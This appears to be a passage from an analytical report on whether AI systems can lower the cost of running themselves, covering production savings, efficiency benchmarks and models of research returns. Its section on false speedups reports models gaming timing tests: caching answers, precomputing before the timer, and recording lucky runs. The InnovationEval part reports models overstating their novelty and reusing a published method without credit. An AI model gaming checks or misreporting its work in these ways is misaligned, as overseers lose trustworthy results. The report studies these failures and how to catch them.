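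Google might have made some of these savings without AlphaEvolve. For the data centres, its engineers also considered a program trained by reinforcement learning. They preferred AlphaEvolve's formula because it performed better and was easier to understand and debug, but the alternative might have recovered part of the 0.7%. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from the arithmetic circuit, but Google's chip-design software independently found the same improvement at a later stage, so AlphaEvolve's contribution there was mainly to find it earlier.

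People did much of the work around the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that the experts spent many months learning how to pose problems so that the system produced valid solutions. At Google, AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to tune a kernel to days, from several months of engineering according to the AlphaEvolve paper, or from weeks according to the announcement. Google put AlphaEvolve on general sale in July 2026, and InfoQ (2026) quotes a customer testimonial from the software company JetBrains: "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision."

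The later results cover more of Google's systems but don't include a figure for the cost of running Gemini. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year after the announcement, reports that the system took two days to find better rules for managing cached data, work that had taken people months. The system also reduced unnecessary writing to storage in Google's Spanner database by 20%. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. A company whose software is less heavily tuned than Google's probably has more to gain.

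Evidence from systems in use is still scarce in this field. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) compares AlphaEvolve's scheduling work with four similar systems whose ideas were tested in simulators or by estimation. Only AlphaEvolve's work is reported to have been used in production.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on their own inference

OpenAI has gone further and used its models to make those same models cheaper to run. The first case with a figure is GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. Until then, OpenAI had divided the requests on each chip into a fixed number of chunks to share the work among the chip's cores. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that no fixed number suits every mix of long and short requests. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, analysed several weeks of customer traffic and wrote rules that divide the work more evenly. With these rules, token generation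 was over 20% faster.

If the chips' total output rose by the same 20%, each generated token took about 17% less chip time. That figure excludes input processing, so the saving on a whole task would have been smaller. The baseline, a fixed division, was also crude, and a human engineer could probably have improved on it too. People led the project, while Codex sketched approaches, set up experiments and helped decide which ideas to pursue further.

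GPT-5.6 followed in July 2026 in three versions: Sol, the most capable; Terra; and Luna, the cheapest. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) gives two figures for Sol's work on inference.

Sol looked for calculations that the chips could do in advance, skip or carry out at the same time, and rewrote the kernels that OpenAI uses to serve its models. This and Sol's other kernel improvements cut the end-to-end cost of serving by 20%. That figure is much more useful than the speed of a single kernel, because it covers the full cost of answering requests. But OpenAI doesn't describe the baseline. The new model had been on sale for only three weeks, and if the comparison was with its first working kernels, some of the 20% may have come from tuning that every new model needs.

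Checking a rewritten kernel is difficult because doing the same arithmetic in a different order changes how the chip rounds the results. A small difference in the output might be harmless rounding or a mistake. OpenAI invested heavily in tools that help check kernels, including a free program called FpSan. The company hasn't published how many of Sol's kernels failed or how much time engineers spent reviewing them.

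Sol also improved its own draft model, the small model that predicts the next tokens in speculative decoding. It designed and ran hundreds of experiments with draft models of different sizes and structures. It then started the training run, monitored it, and intervened when hardware failed or training became unstable. The efficiency of token generation rose by more than 15%. This work is comparatively safe to automate because the main model checks every predicted token, so a bad draft model wastes time but doesn't put wrong tokens into the answer.

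OpenAI credits Sol with two more improvements but gives no figures for them. Sol analysed traffic to find better ways of distributing requests, which "dramatically" reduced costs, and it adjusted settings such as batch size to suit different workloads. Engineers had relied on broad rules for those settings because there were too many combinations to test.

OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly in how much credit they give AI. The engineering post says that Sol rewrote the kernels "autonomously". *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), published a day later, also uses the word, but adds that Sol worked "within a human-led process" and that the kernel work "helped reduce" the cost by 20%. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6 specifically to write good kernels. Most likely, Sol did most of the detailed work, while people chose the goals, built the checking tools and decided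 what to put into use. The 20% would then be their joint result, and neither post separates the shares.

Even so, the work was probably very profitable. If OpenAI spends about $20 billion on inference in 2026, as estimated earlier, cutting just a tenth of that spending by 20% would save $400 million a year. That would pay for 40 of the $10 million instances.

Sol is also well short of the system in the worked example. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), none of the three versions reaches the level of self-improvement ability that the company classes as "High". Even AI that can't do a researcher's whole job has lowered the cost of inference, which is good evidence for the third premise, that AI can do this. It also means an expensive human-level system has to find savings that a cheaper model like Sol would miss.

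### How much of a saving is AI's work

In mid-2026, The Information reported that OpenAI engineers had found a way to cut the cost of inference by more than half. The report relies on one person with knowledge of internal discussions and does not mention AI contributing to the work. If AI had achieved this alone, it would be the largest reported saving from AI's work on its own inference.

The engineers had applied their methods to ChatGPT for visitors without an account, and at one point a couple of hundred GPUs were enough to serve them all. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users* points out that nobody outside the company knows how many GPUs this took before, or whether the saving would carry over to the full product. The method is also unknown outside the company. The Information lists several possibilities, including sending some queries to models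 that need less computation. If those models gave worse answers, part of the saving would not be a gain in software efficiency, which is measured on work of the same quality.

The July figures allow a rough test. If the halving applied to all of OpenAI's inference and included Sol's kernels and draft model, those two gains together would make inference at most about 1.4 times cheaper, which is about half of a twofold saving on a logarithmic scale. The other half would have come from people or from Sol's unmeasured work on distributing requests. If the halving came from separate work, AI's share could be anything from none to all of it. The report is therefore not evidence of how much AI contributes.

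Google's results have the same problem. In *Q4 earnings call*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reported that the company had cut the unit cost of serving Gemini by 78% over 2025. That is a 4.5-fold fall, enough to close a tenfold gap in about 18 months if it continued. Pichai attributed it to better models, greater efficiency and better use of Google's machines, but didn't say how much, if any, came from AlphaEvolve or other AI. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) also reported that engineering and better hardware had made answers in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, cheaper than at any time since launch.

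Chinese developers publish many of their methods, which makes the savings easier to check but doesn't show whether people or AI found them. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek released a free method that can make inference 60% to 85% faster, without crediting AI for the discovery. Anthropic has said that its own models help it get more from its chips, but it doesn't appear to have published a figure comparable to OpenAI's.

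### Price cuts and cost cuts

On July 30, 2026, a day after describing Sol's work, OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% and of Terra by 20%, but left Sol's price unchanged. The company attributed the cuts to its efficiency gains, but Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that cheaper Chinese models had also put it under pressure.

The 20% saving on serving can't by itself explain an 80% price cut. OpenAI may have made other large savings on Luna, started with a high profit margin, or accepted a lower margin to win customers. Outsiders can't tell from the price alone which of these happened. Sol's price, by contrast, didn't fall when serving became cheaper, so OpenAI could keep the difference as profit or use the freed chips for other work.

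Prices can also change for reasons unrelated to efficiency. OpenAI later offered Sol at 20% less for input and 33% less for output, but it guaranteed this promotion only until November 21 (*GPT-5.6 Sol*). It also charged more per token for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4, even though Codex had just made token generation faster.

When the cost of serving a model falls, the developer's own research instances become cheaper immediately, but an ordinary employer has to wait until the price falls too.

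### How many rounds would close the gap

Suppose that Sol's two measured gains applied in full to the $10 million system, and that all of its cost is inference. The kernels reduce the cost to 80% of the original. With a 15% more efficient draft model, the chips produce 1.15 times as many tokens in the same time. If generating tokens makes up the whole remaining cost, and the two gains don't overlap, the new cost is

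$10 million × 0.80 ÷ 1.15 = $6.96 million

Processing input also costs money, and the draft model doesn't speed that up. If half of the remaining cost goes on input, the total is $7.48 million. OpenAI doesn't describe how it measured either figure, so the 20% might already include the gain from the draft model, in which case the cost would be $8 million.

| Assumption | Cost after one round | Rounds to close the gap of 10 | Rounds to close the gap of 100 |
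|---|---|---|---|
| Separate gains, with all remaining cost in generating tokens | $6.96 million | 7 | 13 |
| Separate gains, with half of the remaining cost in processing input | $7.48 million | 8 | 16 |
| The 20% includes both gains | $8 million | 11 | 21 |

OpenAI's reports on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 came about three months apart. If a full round of savings came every three months, the system would cost as much as a human AI researcher after 21 to 33 months, and as much as an office worker after three to five years. Costs would fall 2.4- to 4.3-fold a year, which is close to the software gain of roughly 3.2-fold a year that Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimated for 2024 and 2025, when people did most of the work. Savings like Sol's would therefore have to come more often, or be larger, before we could say that AI had sped up the trend.

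Kernel improvements are unlikely to continue for seven rounds. In Epoch AI's example of a rack of chips serving Kimi, removing every inefficiency would raise output only 1.6-fold, and two cuts of 20% already give a 1.56-fold gain. If OpenAI's software started from a similar position, a third cut would have to come from changing what the model computes. Gains from improving the draft model would also run out once it guesses nearly every token correctly using very little compute.

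Some of the savings also have to be made again for each new model. Kernels written for one design may not suit the next, and a draft model has to be trained to predict the output of the specific model it is paired with. If developers announced a 20% saving on each of three successive models, the total saving would not necessarily be 49%, because part of each saving could come from bringing the new model up to the efficiency of the old one.

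Some evidence suggests that the savings can continue. OpenAI found better ways to balance work across its chips in April and found more in July. It expects progress to speed up as its models become able to work more independently. That is plausible, but the two reports measure different things, so they can't show whether the gains are growing or shrinking.

Much larger savings have come from replacing a big model with a smaller one that does the same task. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 84.4% for $33.27. Three months later, Luna scored 84.0% for $1.33, about a twenty-fifth of the cost. After the 80% price cut, the same run would cost about 27 cents. These costs are for a single benchmark, and Luna may be less reliable than GPT-5.5 at other work. Still, even on the most favourable assumption in the table, it would take about nine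 rounds of kernel and draft-model gains to match the 25-fold saving.

OpenAI credits Sol with improving the software that serves its models, but not with designing or training Luna. An expensive human-level system would probably also have to do that kind of research to close a gap of 100 within a year or two.

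## Checking tests of AI as an efficiency researcher

Efficiency research takes two abilities, optimisation and invention. Optimisation means speeding up an existing program against a fixed score, such as its running time. Invention means finding a new method, which includes choosing what to try and judging whether the results are worth building on. Sol's work on OpenAI's kernels was mostly optimisation, whereas the Transformer was an invention. Companies' reports on their own systems rarely separate the two, but tests can, because the researchers who design them choose the starting point and check the results.

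### Speeding up a given program

Anthropic has given many of its models the same exercise, which is to make code that trains a small language model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Anthropic reports an average speedup of about threefold for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52-fold for Claude Mythos Preview by April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. When Anthropic later re-ran the exercise, Mythos Preview reached a 61-fold speedup and the newer Claude Mythos 5 reached 70-fold.

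A 52-fold speedup in this test doesn't mean that the $10 million system's yearly cost would fall by the same factor, to about $190,000, mainly because the starting code leaves so much room for improvement. Another of Anthropic's exercises, in which the model speeds up a slow kernel, gives an idea of how quickly gains shrink. Anthropic estimates that a person could make the kernel 4 times faster in an hour, 200 times faster in eight hours and 300 times faster in 40 hours, so the last four working days bring only another 1.5-fold gain. Mythos Preview's best result was 399-fold. Engineers at a large developer have spent far more than a day on the software that serves its models, so they have already made the easiest gains.

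The hardware is different too. The AI company Prime Intellect notes in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* that Anthropic's training exercise runs on ordinary processors (CPUs), whereas developers train and serve their models on AI chips. The exercise also concerns training, while most of the $10 million is for inference.

### Gains on code that people have already tuned

The nanoGPT speedrun is a better guide to what AI can add to well-tuned code. In this public contest, people train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

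METR (2026) started agents from the contest's 78th record, which took about 86 seconds, and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the timings. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster. On Anthropic's exercise, the slightly older Opus 4.7 had achieved a 51-fold speedup.

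From interviews with two contributors, METR also estimated that people would need 16 hours of labour, costing about $2,500, for each 1% speedup. At that rate, Opus 4.8 was better value than a person up to a budget of $3,300, when it had achieved a speedup of about 1.3%. Spending beyond that added very little. The result depends heavily on the estimate for human labour. If each 1% really takes $10,000 of labour, Opus 4.8 would be better value up to about $14,400.

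In another track of the contest, entrants try to reach the target in as few training steps as possible. Prime Intellect ran 18 models on it, each with eight GPUs and no internet access. The agents started from a tuned program that needed 3,290 steps. They knew that a better method existed, but not what it was. The human record was 2,600 steps. Claude Fable 5 did best, reaching 2,726 steps after almost nine days, which closed 82% of the gap between the starting program and the human record. GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36%. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the changes that worked all resembled published ones.

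*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (Prime Intellect, 2026) describes an earlier run in which agents tried to beat a human record instead of catching up with one. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 ran about 10,000 experiments, and the best result cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

The cost of a 1% improvement in these cases varies by a factor of about 70:

| Who made the improvement | Total gain | Cost | Cost per 1% |
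|---|---|---|---|
| People, early records, mostly from known techniques | – | – | $200 |
| People, later records | – | – | $2,500 |
| Fable 5, starting well behind the human record | 17% fewer steps | $3,300 | $200 |
| Opus 4.8, starting from the 78th record | 1.5% less time | Up to $10,000 | Up to $6,700 |
| Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, starting from the human record | 2% fewer steps | $28,000 | $14,000 |

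Prime Intellect's costs cover only GPU time, at $2 an hour, and the figure for Fable 5 covers only its best run. The costs for people cover only labour, and a 1% cut in steps is not quite the same as a 1% cut in time. Despite these differences, known improvements seem cheap and new ones expensive for both AI and people. Some of Fable 5's advantage may come from its being a stronger model than the other three.

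### Writing kernels with a thousand agents

Writing kernels is closer to the problem of making inference cheap. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon in which more than a thousand agents, all running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote kernels for 235 operations from real AI models. An agent takes an existing kernel, makes one change and times the result. Another agent then reads the record of every correct kernel so far and chooses what to try next. The team entered kernels for 209 problems in Nvidia's public rankings, and these ran on average 4.40 times as fast as Nvidia's reference code.

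The reference code is an optimised program in PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks, so it is a harder baseline than the one in Anthropic's exercise. The speedup was 11.2-fold over code from PyTorch's automatic optimiser when timed on Amazon's own chips. Those chips ran about 1.2 times as fast as Nvidia's, and the automatic optimiser's code was about half as fast as the reference. The same kernels can therefore have a speedup of 4 or 11, depending on the comparison.

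Nvidia also calculates how fast a perfect kernel would run on each problem. For two of the three sets of problems, this limit is about ten times the speed of the reference code. The agents reached about four times the reference speed, so those kernels could become at most another 2.5 to 2.8 times faster. The first 2% of the kernels tested brought 81% of the total gain. This somewhat overstates how much progress slowed, because the benchmark's score rises less with each further speedup.

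Adding agents did not always speed up the search. At first, agents queued for GPUs that were busy only 13% of the time, because each agent reserved a GPU even while compiling code. Qu and colleagues moved compilation out of the reserved time and made several other changes, and the number of kernels tested per hour rose 3.6-fold with the same chips. In another experiment, they compared the agent that chose what to try next with a simple program that chose by formula. The agent did better on 35 of 38 problems, but only because it completed 2.4 times as many correct attempts in the same time. With equal numbers of attempts, the two did about equally well.

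Qu and colleagues conclude that the rate of reliable measurements, not the number of agents, limits the search. They haven't tested this directly by varying the number of agents. If they are right, a developer that makes its instances ten times cheaper, and so runs ten times as many, will get far fewer than ten times as many useful kernels unless it can also run more tests.

Making the agents read expert reference material didn't improve their kernels. Barber (2026) reports a similar result from the company Together in *Make this forward pass as fast as possible*, where a one-line instruction to speed up the program did better than strategies written by experts. This kind of optimisation may therefore need few skilled people once someone has built a good test.

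### From a faster part to a cheaper model

A kernel accounts for only part of a model's running time, so even a 30-fold speedup of one that takes 10% of the time makes the whole model only 11% faster. *KernelOPT* (2026) reports a kernel that ran 30.75 times faster by itself, while the complete program ran slightly slower, at 0.994 times its original speed. The kernel's inputs may have needed converting to a different format, or starting it may have taken extra time, but the cause isn't clear from the saved timings. In 37 of 126 problems, at least one kernel improved by more than 3% on its own but the complete program got no faster.

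Combining fast parts can also cause errors. *FastKernels* (2026) compared agents' kernels with those that companies use in production. Four agents achieved average speedups of 1.6- to 6.6-fold on the operations they got right, which is good evidence that production code can still be improved. The agents also wrote 71 faster versions of larger modules, but 26 of the 71 gave wrong results when their smaller components were also written by agents. Building each module around the components the agents had already written solved much of this problem and raised the number of correct, faster modules from 45 to 80.

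Qu and colleagues plan to test their kernels in software that serves models, and expect smaller gains there because that software already uses tuned kernels. OpenAI's 20% saving on the full cost of serving is still the best available figure for how much optimisation by AI saves in production.

### How false speedups arise

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced an agent that wrote kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system for GPUs, and reported that these kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster. Within days, outside programmers found that one of the supposedly fastest kernels was slower than the code it replaced. The test had left the correct answer in memory, and a kernel could pass by returning that answer instead of calculating its own. Sakana acknowledged the flaw and withdrew its strongest claims.

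Newer models have found other ways to get a good score without doing the work. In Anthropic's training exercise, Mythos Preview moved all the computation into a function that ran before the timer started, so that the timed part only looked up the result. Anthropic's checks caught this, and the company excluded the attempt from the score.

Luck can also produce a false speedup. After finishing one optimisation job, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, mostly with identical code, to get a better time. Its notes gave a typical time of 7.58 microseconds, but it recorded a single run of 7.473 as its new best. This 1.4% improvement came from chance alone, and it is about as large as the real gains METR measured on nanoGPT. The effect grows with the number of runs. If timings vary by 0.7% around their average, which fits the figures in the notes, the fastest of 160 runs will typically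 be almost 2% faster than average.

A kernel may also work only on the inputs in the test. One kernel from Amazon's system ran 5.73 times faster than the reference and passed Nvidia's official checks, but gave inaccurate results for some other input sizes. Fixing it reduced the speedup to 4.17-fold, but later agents built on the corrected version and eventually reached 15-fold.

Such failures are common. Qu and colleagues report that Nvidia's researchers rejected 14.5% of their own agents' submissions for gaming the benchmark. Qu and colleagues also cite a stricter re-test of an older benchmark, KernelBench, in which the best model's kernels fell from 1.43 times the speed of the reference code to 0.88 times.

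The remedies are mostly simple. Testers can time the code on a machine the agent doesn't control and try inputs the agent hasn't seen. They can also reject any kernel that appears to run faster than the chip's physical limit. To reduce the effect of luck, Prime Intellect required the average of eight training runs with fixed random settings to beat the target by a margin.

Some cases still need human judgement. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable cut the record time for training a small image classifier by 7.6%, to 1.83 seconds. The model also gamed the rules, partly unintentionally, and people had to do substantial regrading to isolate the real gain. Reading the code is a poor safeguard for kernels like Amazon's, whose median length is about 7,000 lines. A saving of 0.1%, which can be enough to justify a $10 million instance, also takes far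 more careful measurement to confirm than a 52-fold speedup.

### Inventing a new method

In InnovationEval, a test by Epoch AI, an agent has to invent a training method as good as one that people recently published. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours, worth about $6,000 at $2 an hour. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

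Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over a strong baseline, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for time reduced the figure to 15%. That gain came from reusing existing methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and both exaggerated the novelty of their methods in their reports. Anyone relying on this research would have to check all of it, which would add to the cost of each finished task.

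Newer models did better, but their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 started to rebuild the method, then gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 fell short even when Owen and Bye gave it the paper. So even with the idea, the models had trouble making it work. But this is only one method, and results on others could be quite different.

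*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions from two papers that were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for tokens and a separate GPU budget. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

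The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed GPU environments, and people stepped in only for practical matters such as a software bug. Their research decisions were much worse. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests that couldn't have settled the question. AI reviewers then identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. One project repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

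Both agents also stopped with more than half of their token budget unused. The first human-level system would be expensive because of the inference it needs, but a larger inference budget would not have helped these agents unless they had also been able to make use of it.

These two rejections should be interpreted cautiously. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and the reviewers had spent months on their own approaches. Also, neither question was about efficiency, where results are usually easier to measure. Mythos Preview did much better on a more measurable problem. Outside testers gave it an unpublished machine-learning task, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to find and implement those four.

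Models' research judgement also seems to be improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what to do next. Another model, which could see how the work had turned out, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's answer better in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%. This suggests progress from one model to the next, but it doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the researchers, since all the examples were human mistakes.

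METR found the same contrast between the two abilities in a single model, Claude Mythos 5.1. According to the report Anthropic published with the model in September 2026, METR judged it markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 at a low-budget version of the nanoGPT contest, though its training may have targeted similar tasks. METR judged it still below expert level at open-ended research. Anthropic says the model isn't close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. The company's threshold for full automation requires AI to replace its researchers at no more than five times their cost. The $10 million system, with a gap of 10, could do the work but would be too expensive to meet that threshold.

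### What a tenfold cut would take

Optimisation alone probably can't close a tenfold gap. If the $10 million system's software has no more room for improvement than Kimi's, the system would still cost about $6.3 million after optimisation. Changes to what the model computes would then have to cut that cost about sixfold to reach $1 million, or about 60-fold to reach $100,000.

Not all of those changes require invention. Distillation is a well-known method, and applying it to a new system mostly means running and checking experiments, much of which AI can already do. OpenAI doesn't credit Sol with training Luna in its engineering reports, but Kirgis and colleagues note that the company has advertised Sol's help with the later stages of training a smaller model, which saved its researchers several weeks, and they identify that model as Luna. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of Luna's 25-fold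 cost advantage over GPT-5.5 depended on Sol. But if AI that is good at optimisation and poor at invention can do most of the work of replacing a large model with a small one, a tenfold cut may not require AI that can invent.

AI may also soon become much better at invention. OpenAI's agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so AI can find important new ideas when a computer can check each step. A new training method is harder to check, because it may work on a small model and fail on a large one. Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues also tested models that now have successors. Scores on Anthropic's training exercise rose from 3-fold to 52-fold in 11 months.

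The contrast affects which work the developer should give to the expensive system. Current models can tune kernels and training code for a few thousand dollars, so using a $10 million instance for such jobs would waste most of the money. To justify its cost, the instance would have to choose which experiments to run and find methods that cheaper models miss. Since no current model does this reliably, nobody has been able to measure how much money it would save.

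## Estimating how fast savings would enlarge the AI workforce

When an instance finds a way to run on less computation, the developer can run more instances on the same chips. Halving the computation per instance turns 100 AI researchers into 200, who then look for further savings. Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly new savings get harder to find.

In a report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the loop with a toy model in which AI researchers write papers. One AI writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double software efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, savings continue but more and more slowly. The second doubling takes six papers, which two AIs write in three months, and the third takes 18, which four AIs write in four and a half months.

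If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second doubling takes a month and a half and the third a little over a month. Taken literally, this version of the model implies infinite efficiency after eight months, but real software would reach some physical limit first.

### What r measures

Researchers summarise this balance in a number called r, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the research done so far, so it keeps growing even if the number of researchers stays the same. If researchers never duplicate one another's work, software efficiency is proportional to

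(cumulative research effort)^r

Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the last.

| r | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
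| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 1.35 times |
| 1 | 2 times | The same |
| 1.07 | 1.9 times | 0.96 times |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 0.71 times |
| 3 | 1.3 times | 0.63 times |

Growth therefore accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. But the affordability gap is finite, so it can close in either case. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7. Efficiency still rises about 30-fold in a little under a year, and by the same arithmetic it would pass 100-fold after about 18 months.

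### How much research the cuts would take

The definition of r also shows how much research it takes to close each gap. The figures below compare the total effort at the end with the effort so far:

| r | Total effort for a 10-fold cut | Total effort for a 100-fold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 1.07 | 8.6 times | 74 times |
| 2 | 3.2 times | 10 times |

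At r = 1.07, the $10 million system would cost as much as a human AI researcher once total effort reached 8.6 times the effort so far, and as much as an office worker once it reached 74 times. At r = 2, matching the cost of an office worker would take 10 times the effort so far.

Extending the past trend gives a simpler estimate of the time. If software keeps cutting running costs 3.22-fold a year, as Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimated from token prices, the tenfold gap closes in 2.0 years and the 100-fold gap in 3.9. Closing the two gaps would take 5.3 and 10.7 years at the low end of their interval, and 1.2 and 2.4 years at the high end. Better chips would shorten these times.

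This extrapolation assumes that research effort keeps growing as fast as it did while the trend was forming. Tadepalli estimates that staff numbers at the leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. At that rate, a company with 1,000 researchers would have about 30,000 after 3.9 years. If it can't hire that many people, AI has to make up the shortfall just to keep the trend going.

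### Tadepalli's two conditions

Most models of the loop measure research in a single unit, so in them enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

The alternative model, from October 2026, divides AI research into many tasks and distinguishes two kinds of progress, capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computation on the tasks it can do. Research needs every kind of task, so doing a lot of one only partly makes up for doing little of another.

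Capability and efficiency must both improve for the loop to keep accelerating. If only capability improves, the developer spreads the same AI labour over more tasks. With 1,000 people and AI labour equal to another 100, research output can never exceed that of 1,100 people. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit research output. On Tadepalli's central assumptions, if AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited free AI labour would raise output to only about 5.9 times what people produce alone.

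Each kind of progress therefore has its own r, and both must exceed 1 for growth to accelerate in the long run. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides two yearly growth rates:

r for efficiency = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

These rates are natural logarithms. The 0.92 is Tadepalli's combined estimate of about 2.5-fold a year, which gives the 3.22-fold figure half the weight. The 0.86 means that effort grows about 2.4-fold a year. With the 3.22-fold figure alone, r would be about 1.36. The 95% interval for r runs from 0.45 to 2.52.

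Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and every 131 days from 2023 onward. Tadepalli uses the faster rate and attributes 46% of it to better software and the rest to bigger training budgets, which don't count when the number of chips is fixed.

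A longer horizon lets AI do more of the research, but how much more depends on how research hours divide between short and long tasks. Tadepalli estimates from the tasks METR uses in its tests that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work it could not do before. If 10% of research still needed people, one doubling would reduce that to 4% and another to 1.6%.

The resulting r for capability is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The evidence on long tasks is limited. Only 15 of the 96 tasks in the sample took people more than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5 hours, whereas a research project can last for months. METR also notes that its tasks have clearer goals than real work and that a program can score them automatically.

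To see how these uncertainties combine, Tadepalli drew random values for the model's six inputs 200,000 times:

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions met, so growth accelerates | 49% |
| Capability fast enough, efficiency too slow | 37% |
| Efficiency fast enough, capability too slow | 7% |
| Both too slow | 7% |

Efficiency was the harder condition to meet in 80% of draws. Growth never accelerated in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it accelerated in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24%.

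The 49% depends on the ranges that Tadepalli chose for the inputs, so, as Tadepalli points out, it is not the probability of accelerating growth. The ranges span the published estimates, but nobody knows how likely each value is, and the estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. The calculation treats the model as correct in every draw, although the model leaves out experiment compute. The 49% is also not the chance that running costs fall 100-fold, because they could fall that far with r below 1, and could take many years to do so with r slightly above 1.

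Human-level AI can by definition do all of a researcher's tasks, so only the efficiency condition is in doubt for the system in the worked example. Tadepalli's model never quite reaches full automation, because some share of tasks always needs people. But models that assume full automation have the same efficiency condition, so the estimate of 1.07 still applies.

### Other estimates of r

Eth and Davidson started from Epoch AI's studies of how fast algorithms improved as more people worked on them. The central estimate of r was 1.4 for image recognition, and estimates for related fields ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. The studies left out both improvements made after pre-training and entirely new abilities. Eth and Davidson thought each omission could have made the estimates too low by up to a factor of two, and settled on a range of 1 to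 4.

They then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 for a developer with fixed chips, since past discoveries may have depended on growing computing power. The top of this range is probably still too high for the affordability gap, because it includes an allowance for new abilities, while closing the gap means making the same abilities cheaper.

In a later Forethought report, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a central value of 1.2, based on image recognition. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill at Epoch AI made separate estimates for language models and image recognition. The figure for chess comes from an earlier Epoch study by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

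| Estimate | Central r | Range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Mainly the cost of running language models |
| Eth and Davidson, growing hardware | – | 1 to 4 | Several fields, with allowances for other gains |
| Eth and Davidson, fixed hardware | – | 0.5 to 2 | The same, adjusted downwards |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Image recognition |
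| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Language models |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Image recognition |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Computer chess |

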